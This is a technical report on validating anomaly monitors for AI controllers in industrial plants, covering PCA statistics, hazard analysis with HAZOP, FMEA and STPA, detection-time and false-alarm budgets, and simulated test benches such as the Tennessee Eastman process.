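# Validating anomaly monitors for AI controllers in industrial plants before deployment

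## AI controllers in industrial plants and the monitors around them

An AI controller is a program that uses AI to set valves, heating, pumps or setpoints in an industrial plant. Some are reinforcement-learning policies, which developers train by trial and error, usually on a simulation of the plant. Others are language-model agents that read plant data and issue the kind of commands an operator would. Engineers can add a monitor, a separate program that reads signals from the plant and the controller and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. Validating the monitor means finding out, before anyone relies on it, which faults it detects, how quickly it detects them, and how often it raises false alarms.

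Some plants already run AI controllers. At ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi works in Japan, a reinforcement-learning controller has set valves on a butadiene purification tower for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by ENEOS's project partner, Yokogawa. Some programmable logic controllers (the industrial computers that run local control loops) now run small pre-trained models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives the example of using such models to keep equipment in a known safe state.

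### The layers of a plant

A process plant has several layers of automation and protection that predate any AI. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), relates these layers to two sets of limits. Normal operating limits cover everyday operation, and the wider safe operating limits mark where a hazard begins.

The basic control system keeps the plant inside its normal limits. Each of its loops compares a measured variable, such as a tank level, with a setpoint and moves an actuator to reduce the difference. When a variable leaves its normal range, an alarm prompts the operator to act. If the variable keeps moving towards the safe limit, the safety instrumented system automatically shuts down or otherwise protects the plant, using its own sensors, logic and valves. HSE asks that this protection be sufficiently independent of the control system, since the failure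 of a shared sensor or power supply could disable both at once.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a reactor and distillation column that make acetone, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks. Four stages determine each valve's position, with later stages taking precedence. The basic control system requests a position, and a supervisor (human or AI) may change the target on which that request is based. The protective logic overrides the result if an interlock is active. The valve then moves only as far as its physical condition allows. If the hydrogen vent can open to only 20%, it stops there even when an interlock correctly commands it fully open.

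An AI controller can enter this order at either of two points. At ENEOS, it moves the actuators. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the tower steady while recovering waste heat. The AI now makes those adjustments within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the AI off.

In the acetone plant, by contrast, a language-model agent works above the control loops. It may change their setpoints, alter the feed rate, start a standby pump or request auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling. It cannot write to a valve, retune a loop or bypass a trip. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that language models belong at this level because their outputs vary between calls and they may name components that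 do not exist or ignore an actuator's limits. CISA goes further and advises that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. It also urges caution with any AI that acts directly on control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

How much time a monitor has depends on where the controller sits. A bad valve command from a direct controller reaches the process at once, unless a limit stops it. A bad setpoint acts through a control loop, and in the acetone plant the loops took between 8 and 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change. That delay gives the monitor more time, but even a loop that is working properly will drive the plant to the bad setpoint.

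### Fault, anomaly, alarm and trip

A fault is a condition in the plant or its controllers that should not be there, such as a stuck valve, a biased sensor, a fouled condenser, or a controller reading the wrong signal. An anomaly is a departure from the normal pattern in the data. *Industrial Process Anomaly Detection using Statistical Process Control*, a worked example from MathWorks for its MATLAB software, makes the same distinction. In it, an anomaly is a time window in which signals go outside their control limits, and a fault is the underlying condition that may cause it.

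An alarm is a signal to the operator, typically a sound, a flashing indication and a message. Foord uses this definition, from the industry guide EEMUA 191, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*. A monitor's alarm may also go to an automatic system that takes control away from the AI controller. A trip is an automatic protective action that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there.

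In the acetone plant, the fault might be a fall in the condenser's cooling effectiveness to a fifth of its normal value. Vapour that no longer condenses then raises the column pressure, and the cooling-water valve opens further to compensate. The pressure and valve readings together form an anomaly. A pressure alarm alerts the operator. If the pressure climbs from its usual 1.0 bar to 1.35 bar, the protective logic trips the plant, stopping the feed, the reactor heating and the steam and opening the cooling valve fully. Foord describes the usual design assumption that the alarm comes early enough for the operator to save production, and that the trip protects the plant if the operator fails.

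Faults and anomalies do not always occur together. A seized standby pump causes no anomaly in the data until someone tries to start it, and a change of feedstock can produce an anomaly when nothing is faulty. A test therefore has to score a monitor against faults that testers know to be present, not against data that merely look odd.

An alarm also has no effect until an operator acts on it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the annunciator, the operator's response and the equipment the operator then moves as one alarm function. Functional-safety standards limit how much risk reduction a plant may credit to such a function, and a similar limit applies to a monitor's alarm.

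### What a monitor computes

At each sampling instant, a monitor takes in a set of readings, computes one or more scores from them and compares each score with a limit. Many monitors raise an alarm only after a score exceeds its limit several times in a row. The readings can include controller outputs as well as sensor measurements. Vyas and Mercangöz feed their monitor 34 process measurements and the outputs of the eight control loops, so that a valve working unusually hard shows up in the readings even while the variable it controls stays near its setpoint.

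The simplest monitors check each signal alone. A high-limit check raises an alarm when a reading reaches a threshold L and clears it only when the reading falls below L − h, where the margin h stops the alarm from flickering. A rate check measures the change between samples and catches a sensor that jumps. Statistical versions derive their limits from data recorded during normal operation. MathWorks applies one to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a test case for research. The detector averages ten chosen signals over half-hour windows, smooths them, and flags any that stray more than five standard deviations from their means. In one simulated run for each of 20 fault types, it flagged ten. Other signals or tighter limits would change that count, but tighter limits would also cause more false alarms.

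Checks on single signals miss faults that disturb the relation between signals. Principal component analysis (PCA) addresses this by learning which readings normally move together. Engineers take data from a period of normal running and standardise every reading (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation). They then find the few directions along which the readings vary most. Let **z** be the vector of standardised readings at one instant, **P** the matrix whose columns are the retained directions, and **Λ** the diagonal matrix of the variances along them. The two monitoring statistics are

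$$T^2 = \mathbf{z}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{\Lambda}^{-1}\mathbf{P}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{z}$$

$$Q = \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{z} \rVert^2$$

Hotelling's T² statistic measures how far the plant has moved along the directions in which it normally varies, relative to its usual spread. Q, the squared prediction error, measures how far the plant has moved away from those directions. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) interprets T² as variation within the known operating pattern and a high Q as a sign of an event that breaks the pattern.

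For example, suppose the standardized readings z₁ and z₂ from two thermometers on neighbouring trays of a column have a correlation of 0.9. The direction "both rise together" then has variance 1.9, and the direction "one rises, the other falls" has variance 0.1. Retaining only the first direction reduces the formulas to T² = (z₁ + z₂)²/3.8 and Q = (z₁ − z₂)²/2. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of readings from normal operation give a T² below about 6.6, and 99% give a Q below about 0.66.

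| Standardised readings (z₁, z₂) | T² | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2 | 1.27 | 0.02 | both within limits |
| 2.7, 2.7 | 7.67 | 0 | T² over its limit: both trays unusually hot |
| 1.5, −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Q over its limit: the sensors disagree |

Every reading in the table is within three standard deviations of its mean, so a limit check at that level would have passed all three rows. A drifting thermometer might produce readings like those in the last row.

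Real monitors work the same way with more dimensions. The one in the acetone plant compresses its 42 inputs to 23 directions and reports a fault after three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart, in which either statistic exceeds its limit. The theoretical T² limit was 42.1, but Vyas and Mercangöz used 67.9, the value that 99% of their normal data fell below, because those data included disturbances and did not follow the assumed distribution. Normal operation would have crossed the theoretical limit more often than the nominal 1% of the time.

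*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) dates the established monitoring procedure to the early 1990s. It also cites work in which PCA, after suitable preprocessing, detected a high proportion of attacks in three public datasets from industrial control systems. Anyone proposing a newer technique therefore has to show that it does better on the plant in question.

A monitor can also compare the plant with a physical model and score the difference, called the residual. In the acetone plant, a drum collects condensed liquid, and the inflow minus the reflux and product flows must equal the rate of change of the drum's contents. If the drum leaks 20 kmol/h, the level controller cuts the product flow by the same amount and the level returns to its setpoint, so a limit check on the level raises no alarm. The residual, however, is now 20 kmol/h, because that much liquid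 enters the drum without leaving as reflux or product. This approach requires the errors in the model and the flow meters to be well below the size of the faults of interest.

If no such model is available, a neural network can learn one from data. PCA uses a similar idea. It compresses the readings and reconstructs them, and Q measures the reconstruction error. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) describes PCA this way. An autoencoder replaces the linear compression with a neural network that can capture nonlinear relationships. A forecasting model instead predicts the next readings from recent ones and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score.

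Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, compared deep-learning detectors of this family on the simulated plant. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reported better detection there than several other methods, most clearly on the difficult faults. On one of those faults, the other methods' error scores were below their limits at many points after the fault began. The ranking may not hold for another plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* summarises a benchmark of 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, in which no method was consistently best across the Tennessee Eastman simulation and two pilot plants.

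All of these mainly monitor the plant, but other checks monitor the AI controller itself. Engineers can fit T² and Q to the controller's training inputs to detect when it is receiving data unlike its training data. For example, a controller trained only at full throughput receives unfamiliar inputs at 70%, even if every pump and valve is working properly. Output checks compare each command with a permitted range and a permitted rate of change.

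The interface to the acetone plant accepts a reactor-temperature setpoint between 325 and 340 K and rejects anything else before it reaches the control loop. Vyas and Mercangöz state that a setpoint inside this range can still lead the plant out of its safe limits, so passing the check shows only that a command is well formed. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control.

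### Why the monitor needs a test of its own

A monitor can fail by missing a fault or by raising a false alarm. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless downtime or safety incidents. Normal operation soon reveals false alarms, but it reveals very little about missed faults because few faults occur. The ENEOS controller ran for 35 days in its first long trial without a manual takeover, which is good evidence about the controller. If a monitor had run alongside it and raised no alarms in those 840 hours, the trial would not have shown whether the monitor was working well or had a disconnected input.

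Testers need examples of faults to measure how well a monitor detects them, but these are hard to get from a working plant. Serious faults are rare, and causing them deliberately, for example by jamming the vent of a live reactor, is dangerous. The plant's archives contain past faults, but seldom with a label that gives the cause and the minute the fault started, and testers cannot compute the detection delay without a start time. Most archives also predate the AI controller, which may move the valves in ways that the old records do not contain.

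Academic researchers have even less data to work with. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) note in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* that chemical companies have abundant process data, but academics cannot access it. The team therefore built a small glass distillation plant around a two-litre vessel and induced the anomalies themselves. They ran 119 experiments and paired most of the anomalous ones with a matching fault-free run. The work is careful and provides real evidence, but few operators could do the same at full scale for every fault that matters to them.

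That leaves simulation as the main source. In a virtual plant, a tester can jam the same valve at a hundred different moments, knows the start of each fault to the second, and can repeat every run without the fault for comparison. However, the results depend on the simulation, and simulated data tend to be cleaner than real data. Arweiler and colleagues obtained excellent results with machine-learning detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman data, but the same methods did very poorly in preliminary tests on data from their own glass column.

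## Deciding what the monitor must catch, how fast and at what alarm rate

A monitor's requirements must specify the faults it has to detect, the longest delay allowed for each, and the number of false alarms operators will accept. If any of these is missing, a useless monitor can pass. For example, without a limit on false alarms, a monitor could pass by alarming continuously, since it would detect every fault immediately. A monitor that never alarms would pass a test that only counted false alarms.

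### From hazards to a list of faults

Process plants usually begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant section by section, combining guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" with quantities such as pressure and flow to describe deviations. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. On the reactor of the simulated acetone plant, the team would trace "more pressure" to a stuck hydrogen vent or a pressure transmitter that reads low. Vyas and Mercangöz chose that plant's trip limits for their benchmark without a formal study of this kind, so this report uses the limits only as an example.

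A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment. Analysts list the ways each component can fail, the effect of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. A failure that nobody would notice is an obvious candidate for the monitor.

FMEA and HAZOP suit valves, pumps and sensors better than they suit a learned controller. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, point out that FMEA relies on dividing a system into modules with defined jobs, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy maps readings directly to commands and has no such modules. An analyst can still list the ways the controller's computer might stop or its output freeze. It is harder to account for a controller that runs exactly as trained but gives a bad command because the plant is in a state that its training did not cover. FMEA would miss this case because no part has failed, and a HAZOP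 team might record it only as "control fault" among the causes of high pressure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly notes that layered control systems can create risk even when every component behaves as intended.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, and component failure as only one way to lose control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the whole plant rather than a broken part, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) suggests listing no more than seven to ten. The analysts then draw the control structure, showing what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. They examine each command for conditions that would make it unsafe. Finally, they work out why a controller might give an unsafe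 command, or why a safe one might have no effect.

Suppose an AI controller sets the hydrogen vent on the acetone reactor in place of the ordinary pressure loop. The loss is injury or damage from a ruptured vessel, and the hazard is a reactor pressure above the vessel's design limit. The handbook gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type | Example for the hydrogen vent |
|---|---|
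| Not provided | The AI controller does not open the vent further while hydrogen is accumulating |
| Provided | The AI controller closes the vent while the pressure is above its setpoint |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI controller increases the heating before it opens the vent |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI controller returns the vent to its usual position before the pressure has fallen |

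Each entry needs a context, because closing the vent is the right action when pressure is low.

The controller might fail to open the vent because the pressure transmitter reads low. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate this fault with an error of −1.2 bar. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, so the faulty reading is 1.8 bar, and a controller acting on it closes the vent. Hydrogen accumulates until the true pressure reaches the trip at 4.0 bar. The transmitter then reads 2.8 bar, still below the setpoint, so a high-pressure alarm on the same transmitter would give no warning.

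The same hazard could also arise if the controller received a correct reading but responded badly at a throughput outside its training, or if the vent valve it commands could no longer open fully. An FMEA would find the faulty transmitter and the restricted valve. It would probably miss the controller's bad response, which STPA can find because STPA starts from the command.

The handbook recommends a form of safety constraint that fits a monitor well: if the hazard occurs, it must be detected and acted on. It also advises analysts to leave the technical solution open at this stage. For the transmitter, a first draft might require the monitor to alarm early enough for the fallback to take over before the pressure reaches 4.0 bar. The draft should also state the size of the error, the range of throughput and that the AI controller is in control, so that a tester can inject exactly that fault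 under those conditions.

For learned controllers, STPA identifies commands that would be dangerous, but not the conditions in which a particular neural network would issue them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed earlier work and found no study that had modelled anything smaller than a whole component.

Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore look for dangerous conditions by experiment. They trained a simulated drone to fly around obstacles and then varied the wind. The drone got past a single tree in every windless run, but in only 55% of runs with wind at 9 metres a second. Even in the windless runs, which all counted as successes, it came closer to the tree than the minimum separation. A plant can apply the same method by running the AI controller across the full range of throughputs, feeds and disturbances before finalising the fault list. Every breach of a constraint should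 go on the list, including those that did not affect production.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that such a search may still miss rare cases. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps.

Researchers have used STPA to specify monitors and tests. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) links each hazard to a set of unsafe control actions and uses the analysis to design monitors. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, each of the nine test disturbances comes from a control flaw that an STPA of the facility identified.

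### How much time the monitor has

The permitted detection delay depends on the process safety time, which is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. *Process Safety Time*, published by the industry body EEMUA, takes this definition from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508-2.

The figures in this example are illustrative. After a fault, the reactor pressure rises steadily from 3.0 bar towards the 4.0 bar trip at 0.05 bar a minute. The fallback needs 5 minutes to take over, and the process needs another 3 minutes to respond. The time left for detection is

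$$t_{\text{detect}} = \frac{4.0 - 3.0}{0.05} - 5 - 3 = 20 - 8 = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

The answer is sensitive to the starting pressure and the rate of rise:

| Starting pressure (bar) | Rise (bar a minute) | Time to trip (minutes) | Left for detection (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 20 | 12 |
| 3.4 | 0.05 | 12 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.125 | 8 | 0 |

The acetone plant's interface accepts pressure setpoints up to 3.4 bar. An AI controller that chose 3.4 bar would be within its permitted range but would leave the monitor 4 minutes to detect a fault instead of 12. The requirement should therefore assume the highest permitted starting pressure and the fastest credible rise. If a fault leaves no time for detection, the monitor cannot prevent the trip, and the specification should assign that fault to the safety instrumented system.

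The 20 minutes in the example are the time to trip. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) distinguishes this from the process safety time, which continues until the process reaches its failure condition, such as the vessel's design limit. The time after the trip point is reserved for the safety instrumented system, so a monitor meant to prevent trips should not use any of it.

The calculation also leaves no margin for error. A common rule of thumb is that safety functions should respond in less than half the process safety time. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) questions the basis for this rule and regards it as a judgement about how cautious to be. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), the process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires a safety function to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time.

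A team could apply the same caution to a monitor, although a monitor is not a safety function of this kind. Halving the 20 minutes would leave 10, and takeover and process response would use 8 of those, leaving only 2 for detection. If there is an independent trip behind the monitor, a smaller margin may be reasonable. The team should record which margin it chose and why.

The 5 minutes for takeover are especially doubtful if the fallback is a person. Angela Summers, president of the safety consultancy SIS-TECH Solutions, told BIC Magazine that many sites credit an operator's response without fully checking that the operator can detect the problem, understand it and act in time. In her example, an inlet valve fails open and the operator tries to close it, as the procedure requires, but it does not move. The operator must then decide what to do next, such as sending someone to the valve or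 isolating the line upstream. Until the team has timed a realistic takeover, both the 5 minutes and the 12 minutes that depend on them are assumptions.

The monitor's confirmation rule also uses up some of the detection time. In the acetone plant, the monitor needs three consecutive high samples to raise an alarm, so the alarm comes at least one minute after the first high sample. One minute is a small part of a 12-minute detection time but half of a 2-minute one.

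### How many false alarms the control room can accept

Researchers usually report a false-positive rate, the share of normal samples that a monitor wrongly flags. The number of alarms in an hour or a shift matters more to operators, and it also depends on how often the monitor samples. A monitor that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If every flagged sample raises an alarm, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 3 false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29.

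The main guides to acceptable alarm rates are the US standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the EEMUA 191 guide. Emerson, a maker of control systems, reports that in all three, the most an operator can manage over the long term is an average of 12 new alarms an hour. The committees that wrote them based their figures largely on their member companies' experience. EEMUA (2024) issued the fourth edition of its guide in November 2024, and a site writing a specification should take its figures from that edition.

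Twelve alarms an hour is 288 a day, and this covers every alarm the operator receives. The monitor has to share that allowance with pressure alarms, level alarms, pump trips and everything else:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day, one monitor | Share of the 288 | False alarms a day, ten monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 1% | 29 |
| 1% | 29 | 10% | 288 |

At 1%, ten monitors on one operator's console would use the entire allowance on false alarms alone. Twelve alarms an hour is not a good target either. The magazine Chemical Engineering notes that operators respond less reliably as the alarm rate rises, and that many sites copy their targets directly from the three publications.

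A daily average also hides bursts. Under a common definition, also given in Chemical Engineering, an alarm flood starts when more than 10 new alarms occur in 10 minutes and ends when fewer than five occur in a 10-minute interval. Poorly performing systems often peak above 250 alarms in 10 minutes, and operators are likely to miss important alarms in such periods. A monitor's false alarms may well occur during the same disturbances that set off other alarms. The budget should therefore include a short-term limit, such as one alarm from the monitor in any 10 minutes, as well as a daily one.

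The number of false alarms depends on how often a monitor produces a score, as well as on its false-positive rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* includes a forecasting network that produces about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample. At a 1% false-positive rate, the network's 144 decisions a day give about 1.4 false alarms, compared with about 29 from the per-sample detector.

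Confirmation rules also reduce the number of false alarms, but it is hard to predict by how much. If each normal sample had an independent 1% chance of crossing the limit, a rule requiring three crossings in a row would raise a false alarm about once a year (0.01³ × 2,880 ≈ 0.003 a day). But normal samples are not independent. The acetone simulation includes changes in cooling-water temperature that last 15 minutes, and one could keep 30 consecutive samples above the limit. The true rate lies between these extremes, and the team can find it only by counting alarms over a long period of normal operation. It is therefore better to write the budget in alarms per day and to state whether a long excursion counts as one alarm or several.

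### Missed faults against false alarms

For any given monitor, a higher limit reduces false alarms and misses more faults. The pair of thermometers used earlier to explain PCA shows the size of the effect. Suppose one thermometer drifts by a fixed amount, measured in standard deviations of its normal readings, and the monitor checks only Q. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the monitor flags these shares of the samples taken after the drift:

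| Drift | Q limit 0.66 (29 false alarms a day) | Q limit 1.08 (3 false alarms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 53% |
| 3.0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The stricter alarm budget barely affects detection of the large drift, but it removes most of the monitor's sensitivity to the small one. A requirement for "detection of sensor drift" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies the smallest drift that matters, which should come from the hazard analysis.

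The monitor can miss a fault in one sample and still catch it in a later one, because it checks every 30 seconds. In 12 minutes it has 24 chances. If the samples were independent, the smallest drift in the table would cross the stricter limit at least once about 73% of the time in 12 minutes, but only 20% of the time in 2 minutes. A plant that can allow a longer delay can therefore use a stricter limit and have fewer false alarms, which is a good reason to set the allowed delay and the false alarm rate together.

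The data used to fit the monitor affect the same balance. According to a 1991 paper cited in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, a monitor fitted to too narrow a range of normal operation alarms too often, and one fitted to too wide a range loses sensitivity.

Because real faults are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a plant has two faults a year that the monitor should detect. At 3 false alarms a day, the control room receives about 1,100 a year, so even if the monitor catches both faults, only about 1 alarm in 550 is real. At 29 a day, only about 1 in 5,300 is real. An operator who has investigated several hundred false alarms is unlikely to respond quickly to the next alarm.

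The right balance between false alarms and missed faults also depends on what the alarm does. If it asks an operator to look at a trend, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If it automatically hands control to the fallback, three false alarms a day mean three unnecessary transfers, each of which may disturb the plant. A team can set a lower alarm threshold for advice and a higher one for automatic takeover, with a separate allowable false-alarm rate for each. If the monitor misses a fault but a working trip protects the plant, the result may be a shutdown. Without that protection, the consequences may be much worse, which justifies accepting more false alarms.

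For the low-reading transmitter, the finished requirement might be:

> When the AI controller is in control, throughput is between 70% and 100%, and the pressure setpoint is 3.0 bar, the monitor shall raise an alarm within 12 minutes after the reactor pressure transmitter starts reading 1.2 bar low. In normal operation, including the disturbances listed in the test plan, it shall raise no more than three false alarms a day and no more than one in any 10 minutes.

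The team must also state what share of injected faults the monitor has to catch in time. The number of runs needed to prove that share is a statistical question for the scoring stage.

The team must set all these numbers before anyone sees a result, or it can choose whichever limit makes its preferred monitor look good. In the thermometer example, a team disappointed by 53% could decide to accept 29 false alarms a day and report 78% instead. A monitor that needs 14 minutes could pass if someone reduced the takeover estimate from 5 minutes to 3.

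*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* fixed its false-alarm budget in advance but set no pass mark for detection, because any pass mark would have been chosen after the results were known. A plant deciding whether to accept a monitor needs a pass mark and has to set it before testing. The team may still correct a number that proves wrong. For example, if drills show that takeover takes 8 minutes instead of 5, the permitted delay falls from 12 minutes to 9. The team should then record the reason for the change and judge the monitor again on new test runs.

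## Building the virtual plant

To test the requirement for the low-reading pressure transmitter, engineers need a virtual plant with a reactor whose true pressure can differ from the transmitter's reading, an AI controller that acts on that reading, a trip at 4.0 bar and throughputs from 70% to 100%. If any of these is missing, the monitor may pass or fail for reasons that do not exist in the real plant.

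### What the test bench must contain

The core of a virtual plant is a set of equations for the process. The acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate has 113 variables. Material and energy balances determine how 41 of them, such as the amount of liquid on each of the column's ten trays, change over time. The other 72, such as the tray temperatures, follow from those 41 at every instant. The program normally advances the simulation in six-second steps.

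Process faults should enter these equations, as the loss of condenser cooling does. The heat that the condenser can remove is

$$Q_{\text{avail}} = U A\,u\,\eta\,(T_1 - T_{\text{cw}})$$

where UA is the condenser's heat-transfer capacity, u the opening of the cooling-water valve, η the cooling effectiveness, T₁ the temperature of the top tray and T_cw that of the cooling water. The column pressure P then changes at the rate

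$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{V - F_{\text{cond}}}{C}$$

where V is the vapour arriving from the column, F_cond the rate of condensation, which cannot exceed what Q_avail allows, and C the capacity of the vapour space.

To inject the fault, a tester reduces η from 1 to 0.2. The valve is normally about 60% open, so even fully open it now gives only a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6) of the usual cooling at the same temperature difference. The column pressure rises, and less liquid reaches the drum below the condenser. In the simulation, low drum level stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the fault, before the pressure reached its trip limit. A tester who only added a rising trend to the recorded pressure would have missed this shutdown.

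Simulated sensors need noise, a sampling interval and, for some instruments, a delay. An analyser may report a composition several minutes after it takes the sample, which uses up part of the permitted detection time. Simulated actuators need limits on how far and how fast they move. The control loops should run at the same intervals as the real ones and reproduce their quirks, such as deadbands. In the acetone plant, the loops update once a minute, and the reactor-pressure loop does not respond to errors of up to 0.015 bar.

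The bench also needs the plant's ordinary alarms and trips. A monitor that alarms after the existing high-pressure alarm adds little. Without trips, a simulation can run on into states the real plant would never reach, and the monitor may get credit for detecting a fault after the plant would have shut down.

The trips in the acetone plant use the true simulated pressure, level or temperature instead of a sensor reading. This is convenient for a benchmark, but it means no sensor fault can disable a trip. A bench for a real plant should also simulate each trip's transmitter. If a trip and a control loop share a transmitter, a simulated fault in it must affect both.

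Finally, the AI controller should connect through its real interface, with the same signals, units, command limits and response time. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated clock while their language-model agent made a decision. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to almost 7 minutes, depending on the model and on how the system checked its proposals. A 7-minute decision could easily come too late for a condenser fault that stops the plant in 13 minutes. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) included this delay in a test on the Tennessee Eastman plant. In one example, the action took effect three minutes after the alarm that prompted it.

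### Where a fault enters the signal path

The acetone simulator keeps separate signals for the four stages that determine a valve's position: the loop's request, the supervisory request, the command after the interlocks and the actual opening. An actuator fault has to act on the actual opening.

Take again the hydrogen vent that can open to only 20%. The pressure loop requests 60%, and an interlock then demands 100%:

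| Where the tester applies the 20% limit | Loop's request | Command after the interlock | Actual opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the valve | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| At the loop's request | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the interlock removes the fault, so the simulated reactor vents normally at the moment a real one would be in danger. The monitor would also receive the wrong evidence before the interlock acts. With a real restriction, the loop requests a larger and larger opening as the pressure stays high, which a monitor that reads controller outputs can detect. If the limit is applied to the request instead, the output stays at 20% and the monitor has no rise to detect.

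Other faults should be introduced at different points on the path. A sensor fault changes the reading but not the true value. A bad AI command enters as a supervisory request, which the interlocks can still override. The tester should record all four signals but give the monitor only those that the real plant measures. If a valve has no position sensor, its actual opening should be used only to score the monitor.

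### Kinds of test bench

Benches differ in how much of the real control system they contain and in where the process model comes from:

| Test bench | What runs | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | Equations for material, energy and flow | Effects of faults that the plant has never had | Anything the equations omit; errors in the real control code |
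| Model learned from data | A statistical model or neural network fitted to plant records | Missed faults and false alarms under realistic noise, within the recorded range | Trustworthy behaviour under faults or conditions absent from the records |
| Operator training simulator | A process model with a copy of the control-room screens and logic | Confusing alarms; slow or mistaken takeovers | Rare misses that only thousands of runs would reveal |
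| Software in the loop | The actual controller and monitor code, connected to a process model | Wrong units, swapped signals, mistakes in alarm logic | Failures of networks, input cards and processors |
| Control hardware in the loop | The plant's type of control hardware, connected to a process model in real time | Lost messages, slow scans, bad behaviour after a restart | Errors in the process model |

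A physics-based model is usually the best starting point for fault injection, because the tester can introduce a fault and use the equations to calculate its consequences. The model can only simulate effects that its equations cover. The acetone model does not represent flooding of the column's trays, for example, so testers cannot use it to check whether a monitor detects flooding.

In plant records, temperature changes move the valve through the controller, and valve movements change the temperature. A model fitted to these records may therefore capture the old controller's responses along with the behaviour of the process, and its predictions may be wrong once an AI controller takes over. Engineers can reduce this problem by adding a small, random-looking test signal to a setpoint. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* did this for ten simulated hours on the Tennessee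 Eastman plant. It varied a purge-gas setpoint because disturbing temperatures risked a runaway reaction. The resulting model is a linear approximation, so it may miss the strongly nonlinear behaviour that serious faults often cause.

If a plant already has an operator training simulator, reusing it can save a lot of work. The simulator may need changes, because trainees can learn without the sensor noise and slow drift that a monitor has to deal with.

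Simulation speed also matters. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* reports simulating 252 hours of operation in 56 seconds on a laptop processor. A bench with real control hardware would need the full 252 hours, more than ten days. It therefore makes sense to run most fault tests on a fast model and repeat a selection with the real software and hardware. Those repeats test the control system, but they still use a process model, which real hardware does not make more accurate.

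### The Tennessee Eastman process

Most published comparisons of monitors use the Tennessee Eastman process. *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) describes it as a test problem for process control, based on a real process at the Eastman Chemical Company. Four gaseous reactants enter a reactor, and a condenser, separator, stripper and recycle compressor recover two liquid products and return unused gas. The plant has 12 adjustable inputs, 41 measurements and 20 preset disturbances. It soon shuts down without automatic control, so any test on it must account for feedback, as in a real plant.

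The Tennessee Eastman process became the standard benchmark because it is public, large enough to be difficult, and includes faults with known start times. Researchers can run different methods on the same data and compare the scores. They still test most deep-learning detectors mainly on benchmarks of this type, according to the supporting information for *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026).

The classic test files are less suitable for judging detection delay. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes each run as 160 normal samples followed by 800 with the fault, taken every three minutes, so the fault always begins after eight hours. A monitor that needs three consecutive high samples would take at least six minutes after the first to confirm it, which is half of the 12 minutes allowed in the pressure-transmitter example.

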